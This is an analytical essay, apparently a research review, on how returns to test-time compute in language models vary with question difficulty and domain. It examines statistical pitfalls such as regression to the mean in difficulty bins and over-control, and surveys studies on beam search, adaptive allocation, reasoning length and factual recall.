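Psychometricians use the term "linking" for putting separate tests on one scale. One way to link two tests is to give both to the same models. Sun and colleagues did a small version of this when they had a language model write new questions to fill gaps in existing benchmarks. They kept the abilities of 12 models fixed, ran the models on each new question, and estimated only the question's difficulty. This works well when the new questions test the same skill as the old ones.

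Between domains, it requires the assumption that each model is equally able in both. Suppose that all the models are one unit weaker in medicine than in mathematics, perhaps because their developers trained them on less medical text. Their chance of solving a medical question is then

σ((θ − 1) − b) = σ(θ − (b + 1)).

The left side describes weaker models, and the right side describes harder questions. Both predict the same results, so more data from the same models cannot distinguish them. A researcher who assumes equal ability across domains will conclude that every medical question is one unit harder than it really is. If only some of the models were weaker in medicine, the fit would be visibly poor, but a weakness they all share does not worsen the fit.

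The time experts take to answer a question can help measure difficulty across domains because it does not depend on how models perform. If medical and mathematical questions take experts equally long but models fail the medical ones more often, a plausible explanation is that the models share a weakness in medicine. But this comparison assumes that an hour of a doctor's work is as demanding as an hour of a mathematician's.

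Shared rubrics also come from outside the models being tested, and they let researchers match questions that require the same level of logical reasoning. But they cannot show that a given level of medical knowledge equals a given level of mathematical knowledge.

A single model's pass rate, corrected for guessing, requires no linking, so it is the natural choice for comparing returns across domains. However, it creates two problems.

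### Why hard questions seem to improve

Researchers often sort questions into bins by a model's pass rate. Snell, Lee and colleagues, for example, used five bins in their study of test-time compute. But a pass rate estimated from a few attempts depends partly on luck.

If a model solves each of 1,000 questions exactly half the time and attempts each one four times, about 312 questions will be answered correctly at most once by chance. A researcher who doesn't know the true rates will call these questions hard, and their average score will be 20%. If the model attempts them again with the same budget, it will score about 50%, an apparent gain of 30 points even though neither the model nor the budget has changed.

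This is regression to the mean. Questions with an unusually bad result the first time will, on average, have a more ordinary one the second time. The easy bin does the reverse, falling from 80% to 50%.

Now suppose that a larger budget really adds 5 points to every question:

| Bin | Correct in four attempts | Score used for sorting | Score with larger budget | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
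| Hard | 0 or 1 | 20% | 55% | 35 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 50% | 55% | 5 | 5 |
| Easy | 3 or 4 | 80% | 55% | −25 | 5 |

The researcher would conclude that extra compute helps greatly on hard questions and does harm on easy ones. Both conclusions would be false.

The size of the error can differ between domains. If half the questions in a second domain have a 5% chance of success and half have a 95% chance, four attempts sort them almost perfectly. The hard bin then gains less than 1 point from regression to the mean, compared with 30 in the first domain. Comparing the two hard bins would suggest a large difference between the domains where none exists.

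The remedy is to sort the questions using one set of low-budget attempts, then measure the baseline with a fresh set at the same budget. In the table's example, the fresh baseline would be about 50% in every bin, and the gain would be the correct 5 points.

Separate samples remove the false gain, but some questions will still be in the wrong bin. Even with 20 attempts, a question with a true pass rate of 30% has a 24% chance of being placed in a bin for rates below 25%. These errors make the bins more alike than they should be, and only more attempts per question can reduce them. Sorting by human error rates or by other models' results also avoids regression to the mean, but then the bins measure a different kind of difficulty.

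### When controlling for difficulty removes too much

A model's pass rate may be low because the benchmark's designers chose unusually hard questions or because the model is weak in that domain. A fair comparison should remove the effect of question selection, which is a confounder. But the model's weakness may be part of the difference between domains that the researcher wants to measure. *KCSAT-ML* similarly warns that difficulty based on models' results mixes the difficulty of the problem with the weaknesses of particular models.

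Suppose that people trained in each subject find a set of mathematics questions and a set of medical questions equally hard. On a single attempt, a model has a 20% chance of solving each mathematics question but only a 2% chance of solving each medical one. With ten independent attempts and a perfect verifier, its score rises by 69 percentage points in mathematics and 16 in medicine. If the researcher instead chooses medical questions that the model also has a 20% chance of solving, the gain is 69 points in both subjects.

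If the model does badly in medicine because its training covered little of the subject, the 53-point difference is real for its users, and matching by pass rate hides it. Statisticians call this over-control, because the researcher has held constant something through which the domain affects the result. If the model does badly because the medical benchmark happens to contain obscure cases, the difference comes from the choice of questions, and matching appropriately removes it. Reweighting two benchmarks to a common mix of pass rates can also hide a real difference.

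Pass rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Human success rates or completion times can help if the people tested are comparable, but they also reflect human weaknesses. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is slow and error-prone for a person, even though it is trivial for a model that can run a program.

How tasks should be matched across domains depends on the research question. Matching by pass rate tests whether extra compute helps more in one domain than in another when the model starts with the same chance of success in both. Matching by human difficulty tests the same thing for tasks that people find equally demanding. A researcher could correctly find no difference between domains with the first method and a large one with the second.

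## What do results by difficulty level show within one domain?

Within a single subject, researchers can sort questions by difficulty without having to link two difficulty scales. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for competition mathematics in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* and found that both the benefit of extra compute and the best way to use it changed with difficulty.

PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, attempted each of 500 test questions from MATH 2,048 times. The researchers then ranked the questions by pass rate and divided them into five equal bins, from bin 1 (easiest) to bin 5 (hardest). With that many attempts, the standard error of a pass rate is at most about 1 percentage point, so regression to the mean should be slight. These bins predicted the benefit of extra compute better than MATH's own difficulty labels did.

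Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the challenge is to draw inferences from it. Their results therefore provide little evidence about factual recall.

### Choosing a method for each question

Their central idea is compute-optimal allocation, which means choosing the way of spending a fixed budget that is most likely to give the right answer. For a question q with correct answer y*(q) and a budget N,

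θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of P(y = y*(q)), with y drawn from Target(θ, N, q).

Here θ is the settings, such as the method and how it divides the budget, and Target is the distribution of answers they produce. Nobody can solve this for a new question because the correct answer is unknown. Snell and colleagues approximated it by finding the best settings for each bin. They chose the settings on one half of the bin, measured accuracy on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

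They measured the budget in generations, where one generation is one sampled answer, and compared several ways of spending it.

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete answers independently, and a trained verifier scores them. The researchers used a weighted version that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. Three solutions that reach the answer 12 and score 0.4 each would therefore beat one solution that reaches the answer 15 and scores 0.9.

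Beam search uses the verifier earlier, while the solutions are still incomplete. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The verifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a correct answer.
3. The search keeps the best four and drops the rest.
4. The model writes four versions of the next step for each survivor, which makes 16 again.
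5. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed, and the weighted vote then picks an answer.

In sequential revision, the model writes an answer, then uses it to write another. PaLM 2-S* could not do this well without further training, so the researchers trained it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. At test time, it was given its four most recent answers, and its answers kept improving over chains much longer than those in its training. But it turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the system picked the best answer from the whole chain instead of taking the last.

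### What happened in each bin

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations. In difficulty bins 1 and 2, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. In bins 3 and 4, it consistently beat best-of-N. In bin 5, neither method made much progress at any budget.

The losses on easy questions probably come from flaws in the verifier. A more intensive search is better at finding solutions that the verifier overrates. The researchers saw some that ended in repetitive, empty steps and others that were only one or two steps long. Most candidate solutions to an easy question are already correct, so the search can improve accuracy only a little, and the verifier's errors can still lead it to a wrong answer. The model rarely solves harder questions by itself, so even an imperfect verifier helps.

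Averaged over all 500 questions, the two methods looked similar at high budgets because losses on easy questions offset gains on harder ones. Beam search would appear to have negative returns on a mathematics benchmark made only of questions like those in bins 1 and 2, but to work well on one made of questions like those in bins 3 and 4.

The best way to use the revision model also depended on difficulty. With 128 generations available, a single long chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of several separate chains worked best on harder ones. This is probably because a first attempt at an easy question is usually close to correct and needs only small repairs, while a hard question may need a different approach.

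### The fourfold saving

Choosing the settings by difficulty bin saved a lot of compute. With search, 16 generations per question nearly matched best-of-N with 64. With revisions, 64 generations did better than 256 independent samples.

These figures leave out the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, so the fourfold saving is what a system could achieve if it already knew the difficulty. Sorting a question into a bin took 2,048 samples, eight times the largest search budget, to save 48 generations out of 64. The sorting also used the answer key. Sorting by the verifier's average score instead kept most of the benefit, but still took 2,048 samples. The researchers suggest training a model to predict difficulty, or using the same samples both to judge difficulty and to answer.

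### Against a model fourteen times larger

Snell and colleagues also asked whether a developer should spend extra compute on answering or on training a larger model. Suppose that a small model costs X to train and Y to run. A model with M times as many weights, trained on the same data, costs M times as much for both. For the same total, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

M + (M − 1) × X/Y = M + 3(M − 1)/R,

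where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number in its training data. The 3 appears because training takes about three times as much compute per token as generating text.

With M = 14, the small model can use about 258 times its usual inference compute when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. The multiple falls as R rises because the compute saved in training is spread over more questions.

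The small model with extra test-time compute usually won in bins 1 to 3 and sometimes in bin 4, especially when R was low. The larger model was usually better on the hardest questions and when R was high. However, the larger model gave only one answer per question, with no extra test-time compute, so the experiment does not show how the two would compare if both could search or revise.

The study covers one domain and one model, which needed special training to check and revise its work. Developers now train reasoning models to do both, so later studies are a better guide to how current systems behave.

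### Moving compute between questions

Snell and colleagues gave every question the same compute budget and varied how the system used it. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, instead moved compute from easy questions to hard ones. They treat the task as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide which slot machines to keep playing.

Their basic algorithm starts with every question active. In each round, the model makes one attempt at each active question, and a verifier scores it. If the score reaches a set threshold, the question leaves the active set. The rounds continue until the budget runs out or no active questions are left. This process identifies hard questions without a separate round of testing.

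Zuo and Zhu prove that, if the verifier is accurate, the number of attempts their adaptive method needs to solve every question grows roughly with the sum of 1/p over the questions, where p is the chance of success per attempt. If every question gets the same budget, the total grows roughly with the number of questions times the largest 1/p. Suppose 90 questions have p = 0.5 and 10 have p = 0.01. The adaptive method needs about 90 × 2 + 10 × 100 = 1,180 attempts on average. Giving every question 100 attempts takes 10,000, and each hard question still has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved.

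The measured benefits depend on the verifier. Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, while accuracy counts only the answer the system finally selects. Each figure in the table is a reported gain over an equal budget, in percentage points, but the two figures in the same row may come from different budgets.

| Benchmark | Model | Gain in coverage | Gain in accuracy |
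|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In mathematics, the accuracy gains are only 1 to 3 points, and the gain on AIME equals one question out of 30. In coding, the two columns are the same because the algorithm could check each answer against the ground truth and stop once it found a correct one. The difference between the domains may come entirely from this verifier, so the accuracy columns do not establish that adaptive allocation suits coding better than mathematics.

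Giving harder questions more compute does not help when the model cannot solve them. Zuo and Zhu collected the MATH-500 questions that a small model had failed 16 times. On these, their basic algorithm for giving harder questions more compute did no better than simpler methods, because it kept giving compute to questions the model could not solve. A version that favoured questions with varied answers did better. On questions still unsolved after 500 attempts, the model's answers tended to be incomplete or badly formatted, and they varied less. Questions grouped together as hard can therefore include some that more attempts will solve and some that they will not.

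*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a model trained to choose in advance between no, short and long reasoning. It mostly chose the two briefer modes for MATH-500's easier levels and long reasoning for the harder ones, although its training did not include the difficulty labels. By the end of training, its answers were less accurate with long reasoning than with the briefer modes, because it used long reasoning for the hardest problems. Anyone who compared the modes without accounting for difficulty would wrongly conclude that long reasoning reduces accuracy.

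### When difficulty does not change the best method

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond and found that the best strategy did not depend on difficulty, which seems to contradict Snell's conclusion. If compute is plentiful, they recommend majority voting over as many answers as possible. If it is scarce, the best choice depends on the type of model. Some do best if the system starts many answers and takes the first to finish, while others do best writing just one.

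In these tests, beam search's accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam grew wider. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B solved 10 of the 30 problems with beam search and 25 with majority voting, though the two methods used about the same number of tokens across the benchmarks.

But Agarwal and colleagues' beam search kept the partial answers to which the model itself gave the highest probability, whereas Snell and colleagues' kept those that a trained verifier rated most highly. A model can easily give high probability to a wrong step. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested neither verifier-guided beam search nor revision, two of the methods whose value had varied with difficulty in the earlier study. They also split the problems only into an easier and a harder half, which could hide a pattern like the one across Snell's five difficulty bins.

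Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn that results become hard to compare when researchers treat different methods as one "budget". *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a theoretical advantage for beam search over best-of-N. But how well beam search works depends on what guides the search, so neither that result nor Agarwal's experiments settle whether it works in general.

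### Longer answers and correct answers

Agarwal and colleagues also compared short and long reasoning on easier and harder problems. The table shows the percentage of answers the six reasoning models got right.

| Model | Easier, short | Easier, long | Harder, short | Harder, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| DAPO-32B | 80 | 54 | 5 | 5 |
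| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |
| R1-32B | 92 | 62 | 33 | 34 |

On easier problems, short answers were more accurate for every model. On harder problems, long answers were clearly more accurate only for Qwen3-32B, and perhaps also for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers say R1-32B also benefits from longer reasoning on hard problems, but a one-point difference is weak evidence for that.

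Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, sorted 100 answers to the same question by length. For reasoning models, shorter answers were more often correct, most clearly at level 5, the hardest level in MATH. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this result, because all 100 answers address the same question.

A model that finds a good approach early finishes quickly, while one that gets stuck keeps trying and may still fail. The length of an answer therefore reflects how well the attempt went, and making the model reason for less time would not necessarily improve its answers. When Wang and colleagues cut off the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, accuracy fell sharply. With a tight enough limit, the reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

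Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, varied reasoning length directly. They stopped two models at set limits between 500 and 16,000 tokens, and added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. On MATH-500, the best limit was about 1,000 tokens for level 1 problems and 7,500 for level 5. On AIME, R1-32B's score rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000.

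The rise is large enough to be convincing, but the decline is only 0.9 points, or about half a problem on a 60-problem test. Zhou and colleagues describe using one fixed answer to each problem, so every score should be a multiple of 1.67%, but neither 55.8% nor 54.9% is. They do not explain the discrepancy. They also found lower accuracy when the model wrote long answers without being made to, but those answers would tend to come from harder problems. The difference between levels 1 and 5 fits the other evidence better than the claim that long reasoning eventually lowers accuracy.

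### The "reasoning floor"

Wang and colleagues also tested whether extra test-time compute can replace training in reasoning. They compared ordinary models such as Llama-3.3-70B with models trained to reason, including a version of Llama 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Even with 256 samples per question, the ordinary models' scores levelled off below those of the reasoning models. *Think Deep, Think Fast* calls this plateau the "reasoning floor", although it is an upper limit on the ordinary models' scores.

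They conclude that ordinary models cannot get past the plateau no matter how much compute they use. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because they deliberately left out trained verifiers, which they acknowledge might narrow the gap. The plateau may therefore be partly due to difficulty selecting the correct answer from those generated, which also limits majority voting.

Majority voting usually beat revision and mixture-of-agents among reasoning models, but models without reasoning training sometimes gained more from the latter two methods. This helps explain why *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* found mixture-of-agents better than voting, since its experiments used a Llama model without reasoning training. Snell's results on revision also apply less to today's reasoning models, because these models already revise their work within a single answer.

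### Tests with current reasoning models

Of several 2026 studies that varied the reasoning effort of recent commercial models, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the effect of difficulty most clearly. It tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems of adjustable size n about what is in front of or behind what. Up to n = 1,024, raising the effort from low to high increased accuracy from 97.7% to 99.9%. At n = 2,048, the same change increased it from 64.5% to 94.0%. The gain was about 2 points on the smaller problems and almost 30 on the largest, although the type of task was the same.

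Even at a fixed size, wording affected how hard a problem was for this model. On equivalent versions of the largest problems, accuracy rose only from 53.0% to 65.0%.

*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found a different pattern on mazes. GPT-5.4 solved 12 without reasoning, 85 with low effort and 91 with medium effort. In the hardest group, it solved 13 of 16 at both low and medium effort. GPT-5.5 solved all 16 at medium effort, so using a better model raised the score in this group when increasing GPT-5.4's effort from low to medium had not. With only 16 mazes, this is suggestive at most. The Claude models in the same test solved between 2 and 6 mazes whatever their reasoning settings.

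The gain from more effort can depend as much on the model as on the task. On the 161 general tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% at low effort to 55.9% at high effort, while GPT-5.4 rose from 57.8% to 60.2%. The same tasks were not equally hard for the two models.

A model also may not use a larger token allowance. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 scored 12.7 points higher with medium reasoning than with none. Moving from low to medium added only 0.6 points, although it raised the allowance eightfold. At medium, the model used an average of 590 tokens per question out of an allowed 8,192. The gain from low to medium was small partly because the model stopped early, and a cap of 4,000 tokens might hardly have affected its average score.

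*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy levels off at lower compute on GSM8K and MATH-500 than on AIME 2025 and GPQA. This agrees with the other findings, but the study compared 19 models that each answered in a single pass. Models that use more compute may also be better for other reasons, so the study does not isolate the effect of compute.

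### Do gains peak at middle difficulty?

Results are mixed on whether extra compute helps most on questions of medium difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual argument that it does: a weak model mostly repeats its failures, a strong one has already solved most questions, and a model in between has correct solutions within reach. Snell's bins broadly fit this argument, since the hardest fifth of the questions barely improved. But *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* found slightly larger gains on hard questions than on medium ones, and GPT-5.4 gained most on the largest logic problems.

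For repeated sampling with a perfect verifier, the location of the peak follows from the budget. Going from 1 attempt to k raises the chance of success by

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^k,

which is largest when p = 1 − k^(−1/(k − 1)). With 2 attempts, the questions that gain most are those with p = 50%. With 10 attempts, the peak is at 23%, with 100 it is at 4.5%, and with 1,000 it is at 0.7%. The most responsive questions are always those of intermediate difficulty for that budget, but at large budgets they are ones that most people would call very hard.

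For longer reasoning, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a question's difficulty as the length of the shortest reasoning that lets the model answer it correctly. By this definition, harder questions start to benefit at larger budgets.

The edges of the bins can move the apparent peak even when the data stay the same. Suppose that a benchmark has five equal groups of questions:

| Success rate on one attempt | Gain with 10 attempts | Gain with 100 attempts |
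|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 67 | 70 |
| 5% | 35 | 94 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 9 |

With 100 attempts, a researcher who uses these five groups as bins will find that the fourth gains most and the hardest gains little. If another researcher calls questions hard when their success rate is below 25%, medium from 25% to 75%, and easy above that, the two hardest groups merge into one bin. That bin gains 52 points on average, compared with 50 for medium questions and 5 for easy ones. The second researcher therefore reports that the hardest questions gain most, while the first reports a peak before the hardest level. With 10 attempts, the second researcher would instead find that medium questions clearly gain most, at 49 points, compared with 18 for hard questions and 5 for easy ones.

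Differences in how the published studies define their hardest questions probably explain much of the disagreement between them. Snell's fifth bin held the hardest 100 questions for PaLM 2-S*, many of which the model may almost never have solved. The hard bin in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* included every question with a baseline below 25%, and its average baseline was 8.4%, so it must have included many questions the model could sometimes solve.

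The difficulty that equal-sized bins represent also depends on the model. If a newer model solves 90% of MATH questions almost every time, nearly all its room for improvement is in the hardest fifth of questions, so gains will peak there. The selection method can also move the peak, since voting lowers accuracy on some hard questions.

Studies that report gains for "hard" questions therefore need to state the success rates in each bin. Hariri and colleagues have released about 1.4 million attempts at competition mathematics and graduate-level knowledge questions. Other researchers could sort these attempts with different bin edges to see how far the peak moves.

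## Do domains still differ when difficulty is held equal?

A researcher who wants to know whether a subject itself affects the returns to compute can compare equally hard questions instead of whole benchmarks. Demographers do something similar when they compare death rates between countries whose populations differ in age. For two benchmarks, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the questions of both benchmarks into the same levels of difficulty, using the model's success rate at a low budget.
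2. Measure the gain from a larger budget at each level, separately for each benchmark and with a fresh baseline.
3. Choose one difficulty mix and use it for both benchmarks.
4. Multiply the gain at each level by that level's share of the chosen mix, and add up the results.

Benchmarks A, B and C gained 18.1, 35.3 and 9.5 points when the model went from 1 attempt to 10. These gains differ only because the benchmarks contain different proportions of easy, medium and hard questions. In all three, easy questions gained 10.0 points, medium ones 55.1 and hard ones 0.9. If each difficulty level gets a third of the weight, every benchmark gains 22.0 points. The differences also disappear with any other weights, provided all three benchmarks use the same ones, and with any other number of attempts.

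*StudentBench* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment in education. It compares AI and human tutors who prepare people for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Students' starting scores differed between tutors, so the study estimated how much each tutor's students would have learned if all tutors had students with the same distribution of starting scores. It did this separately for the quantitative and verbal sections, so it did not have to compare difficulty between subjects.

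Reweighting makes the estimated gain less precise. If benchmark A has 100 questions, only ten are hard, and those ten get a third of the weight. Assuming results vary equally at every difficulty level, A's adjusted gain is about as precise as one from 55 questions that already had the target mix of levels. For C, the equivalent is 32 questions. If a benchmark has no questions at some level, reweighting cannot estimate the gain there.

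When domains do differ, the mix of easy and hard questions can also change which one appears to gain more. If extra reasoning adds 5 points on easy questions and 30 on hard ones in law, but 15 and 20 in mathematics, then mathematics gains more when 80% of the questions are easy (16 points against 10), and law gains more when 80% are hard (25 against 19). Researchers should therefore report the gain at each difficulty level as well as the adjusted total.

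Some evidence suggests that difficulty explains much of the variation between real curves. Truong and colleagues estimated models' abilities from easier questions and used those estimates to predict repeated-sampling curves on harder questions. The predictions were close to the measured curves. The ability estimates also carried over between the benchmarks they tested, though they may not carry over between subject areas.

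### A difference hidden among the hardest questions

Domain D has the same mix of questions as B (20% easy, 60% medium and 20% hard) and the same success rates on the easy and medium ones. They differ only on the hard questions, which the model can never solve in D (p = 0) but solves once in a thousand attempts in B (p = 0.001).

| Attempts | Score in B | Score in D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
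| 10 | 59% | 59% |
| 100 | 82% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 80% |

At 100 attempts, the two domains look almost the same. Going on to 10,000 adds 18 points in B and nothing in D.

D's hard questions are harder than B's, so the difficulty mixes differ if every p is known exactly. But researchers have to estimate p, and they cannot easily tell a very small value from zero. Snell and colleagues used 2,048 attempts. A model would fail all of them 13% of the time on a question with p = 0.001, and 81% of the time on one with p = 0.0001. After 2,048 failures, a success rate of about 0.15% is still plausible, and at that rate the model would almost certainly solve the question within 10,000 attempts.

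With 2,048 attempts at each of 20 hard questions, the model would solve about 17 of the questions in B and none in D, so a researcher would probably notice the difference. With 32 attempts, the model would on average solve fewer than one question in B, so the researcher would put both groups in the hardest bin and treat them as equally difficult.

A pass rate of zero may be due to the domain itself. A model might never have learned the facts needed to answer D's hard questions, while B's require a long calculation that the model occasionally gets right. Matching the domains by estimated pass rate would then hide a real difference.

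### Routes, calendars and logical formulas

In their Microsoft study, Balachandran and colleagues also found that test-time compute helps less as problems get harder. Several of their tasks have adjustable difficulty, so their results offer a way to separate the effects of difficulty and domain.

In the travelling-salesman task, the model has to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. The test set has 800 maps at eight difficulty levels, from 6 cities to 13. GPT-4o made up to 256 attempts at each of 100 easy maps and 100 hard ones, and a map counted as solved if any attempt was right. The score rose from 42% to 95% on the easy maps but did not improve significantly on the hard ones. The gain from extra attempts therefore differed greatly between easy and hard maps, even though the task, model and method were the same.

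Even the easy maps must have varied in difficulty. With the same 42% chance of solving every map, GPT-4o would have solved 93% of them within five independent attempts and more than 99% within ten.

Luck may also explain some of GPT-4o's gain from repeated attempts on the smallest maps, which have few possible routes. Six cities allow only 60 routes, so a random guesser with 256 tries and a perfect verifier would find the best one 99% of the time. With seven cities and 360 routes, the figure is 51%, and with 13 cities there are about 240 million routes. GPT-4o was clearly doing more than guessing, since a single random guess on a six-city map succeeds less than 2% of the time.

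In calendar planning, the model has to find a meeting time that satisfies everyone's constraints, and difficulty is the share of time slots that the constraints rule out. As difficulty rose, the reasoning models wrote more and kept more of their accuracy than on the route task, where the amount of reasoning levelled off at about level 6 while accuracy fell quickly. Balachandran and colleagues took this as a sign that the models used longer reasoning more effectively in calendar planning.

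They may be right, but nothing shows that adding a city to a map raises difficulty as much as ruling out another tenth of the time slots. The calendar problems also seem easier overall, since three reasoning models scored at least 80% on them, while the best score on routes was 56.4%. A fairer test would use route and calendar problems that the same model solves equally often with little compute, then give the model more compute on both.

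The study comes closer to this when it compares routes with logical formulas. In the 3SAT task, a model has to assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true, or recognise that no assignment works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored almost the same on both tasks, with 12.9% on formulas and 13.4% on routes. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 96.1% on formulas but only 56.4% on routes, so its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 40 points larger on formulas.

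Balachandran and colleagues suggest that verification explains the gap. A model can check a proposed assignment by going through the formula, but confirming that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it. If they are right, the tasks have a real difference that difficulty measured at a low budget does not capture.

Equal averages can hide different mixes of difficulty, which weakens this conclusion. The researchers also suspect that ordinary models often gave an assignment when the correct answer was that none existed. Their low scores on formulas may partly reflect this mistake about the task, which a reasoning model could avoid without much extra compute. Finally, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are different models, so the gap between them does not measure the returns to compute for either one.

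### Small gaps on multiple-choice tests

Balachandran and colleagues also scored each model on the best of its five answers, and compared the lowest of these scores with the best reasoning model's average. The gap was 3.5 points on GPQA and 5.5 on SpatialMap, which asks about the relative positions of places. It was about 20 points on a maze task and almost 35 on a task about routes. They concluded that, on GPQA, an ordinary model with a good verifier could nearly match today's reasoning models.

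Guessing could also explain the gap, although this is an inference from the question format and not one that Balachandran and colleagues propose. On a four-option test such as GPQA, a model that guessed at random five times would score about 76% if a perfect verifier picked out any correct guess. The three best reasoning models scored between 76% and 78%, so the gap would be small even if the other model knew no science.

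Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because the maze questions are also multiple-choice and have a large gap. Perhaps models kept choosing the same wrong options on the mazes, so extra attempts added few new guesses. For SpatialMap, the researchers suggest that the benchmark is close to saturation and its questions are too easy for reasoning to help much. In either case, the small gaps on GPQA and SpatialMap are weak evidence of how science or spatial reasoning responds to compute.

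Reasoning models scored over 25 points higher on GPQA's physics questions than on its chemistry and biology questions. Balachandran and colleagues present this as evidence that extra compute does not benefit all domains equally, but the gap is in final accuracy, not in gains from extra compute. GPQA has no difficulty labels, so the physics questions may have been easier for every model. The biology score also has a standard error of up to 11 points because it is based on only 19 questions.

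Their results on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, could support a better comparison. Reasoning models had larger advantages in number theory and algebra than in geometry and discrete mathematics. Each problem is labeled with a topic and one of ten difficulty levels, but the study reports results by topic and by level separately. Combining the labels would show whether the topics still differ when they have the same mix of difficulty levels.

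### Recalling facts

Factual recall is a stronger candidate for a domain where extra compute helps little. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models, without access to outside information, on 800 questions from SimpleQA and all 824 from FRAMES. SimpleQA questions ask for single facts, such as who received a particular award in 2010. FRAMES questions often require combining facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

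For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, but its scores barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained 18 and 28 points on FRAMES, but mainly because their smallest budgets cut off their reasoning. Majority voting didn't help much either. The largest gain Zhao and colleagues report from it is 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 15 answers instead of one.

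They did not control for difficulty, and SimpleQA's questions had already been filtered for difficulty. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that the question writers checked each question against four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong.

If each answer had an independent chance p of being correct, a question would pass the filter with probability 1 − p⁴. The filter would keep about 4% of questions with p = 0.99, 34% of those with p = 0.9, and 94% of those with p = 0.5. It therefore removes most of the easiest questions and keeps nearly all the hard ones, including any that the models could never answer. A fair comparison with mathematics would use mathematics problems that had passed the same filter.

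The filter does not create a ceiling, since GPT-5 scored about 40% on SimpleQA and had plenty of room to improve. Smaller models, however, may have been too close to the floor. Qwen3-8B scored only 3% to 4%, and its flat curve may resemble GPT-4o's on the hard maps.

The curves also look flat partly because they start after the model has already done some reasoning. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues compared a little reasoning with almost none:

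| Model and benchmark | Little or no reasoning | Low reasoning budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1% | 41.4% | 21.3 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6% | 64.9% | 50.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 23.0% | 25.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, FRAMES | 50.4% | 52.8% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 4.0% | 3.4% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, FRAMES | 8.6% | 18.3% | 9.7 |

GPT-5 doubled its score on SimpleQA with an average of only 477 reasoning tokens, so the claim that extra compute doesn't help factual recall is too strong for this model. That claim fits the later part of the curve much better than the beginning.

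The prompt told GPT-5 to answer only when sure, so some of its gains came from answering more often. On FRAMES, it attempted 25% of the questions with minimal reasoning and 80% with a little more. If its accuracy on attempted questions had stayed at 58%, the extra attempts alone would have raised its score from 14.6% to about 47%. On SimpleQA, attempts rose only from 45% to 56%, so most of the gain came from higher accuracy on the questions it attempted.

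GPT-5 started at similar scores on the two benchmarks but gained more than twice as much on FRAMES. This suggests that reasoning helps more when a question requires combining facts than when it requires only one. However, the change in attempts and a possible difference in the mix of difficulty could also explain the larger gain.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for a real difference. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Let A be the correct answer, R the final answer, and M the trained model. For any question c,

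I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c),

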